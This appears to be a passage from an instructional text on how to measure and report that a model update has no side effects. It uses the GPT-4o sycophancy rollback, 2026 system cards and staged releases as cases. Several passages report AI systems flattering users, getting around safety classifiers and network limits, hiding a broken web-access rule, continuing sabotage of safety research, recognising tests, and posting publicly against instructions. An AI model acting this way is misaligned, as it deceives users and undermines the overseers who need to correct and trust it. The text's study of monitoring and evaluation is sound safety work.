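| Inputs | Missing | Opening questions in English, drawn at random from those that visitors asked in April and May |
| Number of samples | 60,000 answers | 30,000 questions, with one answer from each model |
| Judge errors | Missing | Recognises 90% of insulting answers and 80% of wrong facts, equally well for both models; librarians reread every flagged answer |
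| Power to find planted effects | Missing | The open-ended search found 14 of 20 |
| Result | No side effects | Insults: none, so a rate below 1 in 9,000. Wrong facts: 600 before and 630 after, an increase below 0.36 percentage points, within the margin of 0.5 set beforehand. Other: suggests further books in 12% of answers, down from 19% |
| Conditions that void it | Missing | Any change to the model, vector, strength, temperature or system prompt; new tools; other languages; longer conversations |

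The limit for insults is 3/(0.9 × 30,000), or 1 in 9,000. For wrong facts, the two rates are 2.0% and 2.1%, and the standard error of the difference is 0.116 points. The 95% upper limit on the difference is 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.116 = 0.29 points, or 0.36 points after dividing by 0.8 to account for errors the judge misses. If the library gets 1,000 questions a day, these limits correspond to about one insult every nine days and almost four additional wrong answers a day. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

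The figures in the careless version are all correct, and so is its claim of no significant change (the p-value is about 0.39). But it leaves out the loss of book suggestions. Someone might argue that shorter answers contain fewer suggestions, so the loss is part of the intended change. The librarians should decide whether it is, and they can only do so if somebody tells them about the loss.

The complete version still has weaknesses, but it includes the details readers need to find them. If the judge's 90% comes from recognising 45 of 50 known insults, its true recognition rate could be as low as 78%, which would loosen the limit to 1 in 7,800. The search found 14 of 20 planted effects, which is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 46% to 88%.

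### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or geared to pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reinforcement learning reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

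Before launching the combined model, OpenAI ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. No launch test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the experts' doubts against the good test results and launched the model.

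The A/B test had an advantage over most tests because its inputs came from real use. Its weakness was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. People who enjoy flattery give it good ratings, so this side effect probably improved the scores that were supposed to reveal problems. Training had also rewarded the model for the same kind of rating. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have made the measurements more precise, but it would not have corrected this flaw.

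Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of automated tests and the A/B test outweigh the experts' doubts. In hindsight he is right, but experts who try many updates will sometimes feel that something is off when nothing is, and OpenAI does not report how often this happens. The doubts might have been most useful as a reason to test further. OpenAI could probably have settled the question before the launch by having a judge rate a few hundred answers from each version for flattery.

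OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects".

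OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not actively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

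The new sycophancy tests address the failure that had just happened. The blocking rule could do more in the long run because it also covers problems that nobody has a test for. A short statement before the launch might also have helped by showing readers what to test next: "Offline tests and user ratings look good. We have not measured sycophancy. Some expert testers think the behaviour is slightly off."

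### How developers word their findings in 2026

Developers publish a *system card* with most new models, describing the tests and their results. The 2026 cards report unwanted changes, usually as "regressions", meaning that the new model does worse than an older one. Anthropic's summary for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions "a few minor regressions" and names them. The model had become easier to mislead with harmful system prompts and with answers that someone else had begun for it. Whether these regressions are minor depends on their size and on who uses the model, so a claim that they are minor should include a measurement of their size.

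In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to claude.ai's system prompt largely dealt with these and some child-safety problems. But a company that builds its own app on the model writes its own system prompt, so its users may still get the worse answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a claim close to "none found". Automated monitoring of Anthropic's internal use of the model found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in "less than 0.01% of monitored completions" (pieces of text generated by the model). The monitoring "did not surface any instance" of four more serious behaviours, including overtly malicious actions and *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test.

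"Did not surface" is a good choice of words, because it describes the search and makes no promise about the model. The card also names the behaviours and describes several of the attempts, so readers can judge how serious those were. Other parts of a complete statement are missing or weak:

- The inputs are internal traffic and include some test transcripts, so they are not a sample of public use.
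- The findings cover earlier versions of the model as well as the final one.
- The section gives neither the number of completions monitored nor the share of such behaviour that the monitoring would miss. It refers to an earlier risk report for the method.
- It names no change in the model or its use that would void the result.

The card doesn't give the total number of completions monitored, but a reader can work out a minimum. It describes at least five attempts to get around restrictions. If these make up less than 1 in 10,000 completions, Anthropic must have monitored more than 50,000. If the judge missed nothing in 50,000 completions, the rule of three would put the rate of each unseen behaviour below 0.006% of internal use. The real total may be much larger, which would lower this limit, but any misses by the judge would raise it. Anthropic could remove the guesswork by publishing the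 total and the judge's miss rate.

The card's opening summary is worded more strongly than the section it summarises. It reports "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion", whereas the section rules out only "overtly" malicious actions and "long-horizon strategic" evasion. The section also describes a case where the model broke an explicit rule about web access and did not tell the user, which some readers would call evading oversight. Qualifiers are easy to lose in a summary, which is the part most people read.

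A statement by the UK AI Security Institute, printed in the same Anthropic card, is more nearly complete. The institute gave the model transcripts in which it had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, and counted how often it actively continued. The statement specifies that the model was a pre-release version, and gives the temperature and reasoning setting. The model continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5. With the count reported, a reader can calculate a 95% upper bound of about 0.4%, assuming that the samples are independent.

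The institute also says the real rate could differ because Opus 5 may recognise tests and behave better in them. In one of the institute's tests, Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when asked to tell real transcripts from the institute's imitations. The only danger the scenarios cover is research sabotage.

A claim of no side effects has to specify the whole system it covers. In the released version of Opus 5, for example, safety filters pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made several scores slightly worse, because Opus 4.8 had done worse on those tests. A claim based only on tests of Opus 5 would therefore have been too favourable for the product people use. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since the older model is less capable of helping with something dangerous.

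Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. It found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked, but noted that the draft left out the model's behaviour when directing other AI agents and understated how often the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the section and published the review. Other developers could copy this check with little effort. A person from outside the company would be a better reviewer, because a model from the same developer may overlook the same things as the model under test.

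The main text of a new model's system card can't include eight details for each of several hundred findings without becoming unreadable, but a table in an appendix could list the sample sizes and miss rates.

### Staged release and monitoring

Real use provides far more inputs than testing does, in their actual proportions, including some that no tester thought of. Jones and colleagues note that a developer may test a model on thousands of examples and then deploy it to answer billions of queries a day. In a *staged release*, the developer gives the changed model to a small group first and expands access only if nothing goes wrong.

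Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, a side effect appears in 1 in 100,000 of them, and users report 1% of the cases. Each stage lasts a week.

| Stage | Answers | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 7,000 | 0.07 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 1% of users | 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10% of users | 700,000 | 7 | 99.9% | 7% |
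| All users | 7 million | 70 | over 99.99% | 50% |

If someone checked every answer, they would have a 54% chance of finding the side effect within the first two weeks and would almost certainly find it by the end of the third. If the developer relies on user reports, there is a roughly even chance that the side effect is still unknown after a month. A period without reports puts an upper bound of 3/(ρ · n) on the side effect's rate, where n is the number of answers and ρ is the share of cases that users report. If users report 1% of cases, a week of full use with no reports gives the same bound as 70,000 answers in which a perfect judge finds no side effect.

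For side effects that users don't recognise, ρ is close to zero and a lack of reports provides no bound. A user who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may never learn it was wrong. Someone whose assistant has become slightly less willing to mention a political party sees only their own conversations, each of which looks normal. Even when users notice a change, as with GPT-4o, they may reward it.

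A developer can partly address this by keeping a random group of users on the original model for a few weeks and having a judge compare answers from both groups. Random assignment makes the two groups' questions similar at the start, although their conversations can diverge later. Volunteers are less suitable because people who sign up to test a new version probably use it differently from everyone else.

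OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release that worked. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model took kinds of unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured, such as working around limits that earlier models had stayed within. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because single steps could look acceptable when the sequence was not. It then restored limited access.

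Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on familiar failures but weaker evidence about new ones, because the team designed the safeguards with the old failures in mind.

#### Drug safety after approval

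Medicine faces the same problem with new drugs. A drug has usually been tested on at most a few thousand patients when a regulator approves it, so a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients may well have gone undetected. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers. They can require further studies, add a warning, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it.

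Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of reactions, and the regulator often doesn't know exactly how many people take the drug. The regulator can instead compare how often a reaction appears in reports about that drug and in reports about other drugs. If 12 of 400 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (3%), compared with 1,000 of 200,000 reports about all other drugs (0.5%), the *proportional reporting ratio* is 3/0.5 = 6. A high ratio is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug is the cause, since news coverage, for example, can prompt many reports. A developer could compare complaints about a changed model with complaints about the original in the same way.

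Such reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare. Doctors connected thalidomide with birth defects partly because the malformed limbs were so unusual. Heart attacks are common in older people, so a few extra among patients who take a painkiller attract little attention. Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial with a placebo group showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. Small increases in a language model's ordinary errors are similarly hard to spot from complaints, so finding them requires a comparison group.

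Developers who store conversations with users' consent have one advantage over drug regulators, because they can write a judge for a newly suspected behaviour and run it on last month's answers. However, a drug stays the same for decades, while OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and the count of answers without side effects has to restart with each update.

### How strict the claim should be

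The number of people a side effect reaches before it ends is roughly

r · v · t

where r is its rate, v the number of answers per day and t the number of days from release until the old model is back. For GPT-4o, t was about five days. With a million answers a day and a rate of 1 in 100,000, five days mean 50 cases. If it takes the developer 100 days to notice, they mean 1,000.

If the side effect is clumsy sentences, 50 or even 1,000 cases do little harm, and "none found" with a staged release is a reasonable standard. Dangerous advice about overdoses is different because one case may kill someone. To keep the expected number of cases below 0.01 over the same five days, the rate would have to be under 1 in 500 million, and showing that by sampling would take 1.5 billion clean answers. A developer would do better to limit the change by design, for example with a gate that leaves questions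 about medicines to the original model. The developer then has to test how often the gate fails to recognise such a question, which is easier to measure.

Restoring the old model ends a side effect but does not undo what it has already caused. The long-running model that OpenAI tested posted a result to a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other people had already seen it, and six later records in the same programming contest cite it. Little harm came of this, but closing the entry would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted private data. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because anyone may have kept a copy. In both situations, withdrawing the model later helps less, so the developer needs a stronger claim of no side effects before release.

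The same reasoning can apply before a model reaches users. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

Strict standards cause harm when they delay a fix. Suppose the current model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 questions, and a fix would reduce that to 1 in 10,000. At a million answers a day, each extra week of testing before release means about 6,300 harmful answers that the fix would have prevented. If the developer can restore the old version within hours, it might reasonably release the fix to a small group after a short search for side effects, report what the search covered and that it found nothing, and continue testing while people use the new version.
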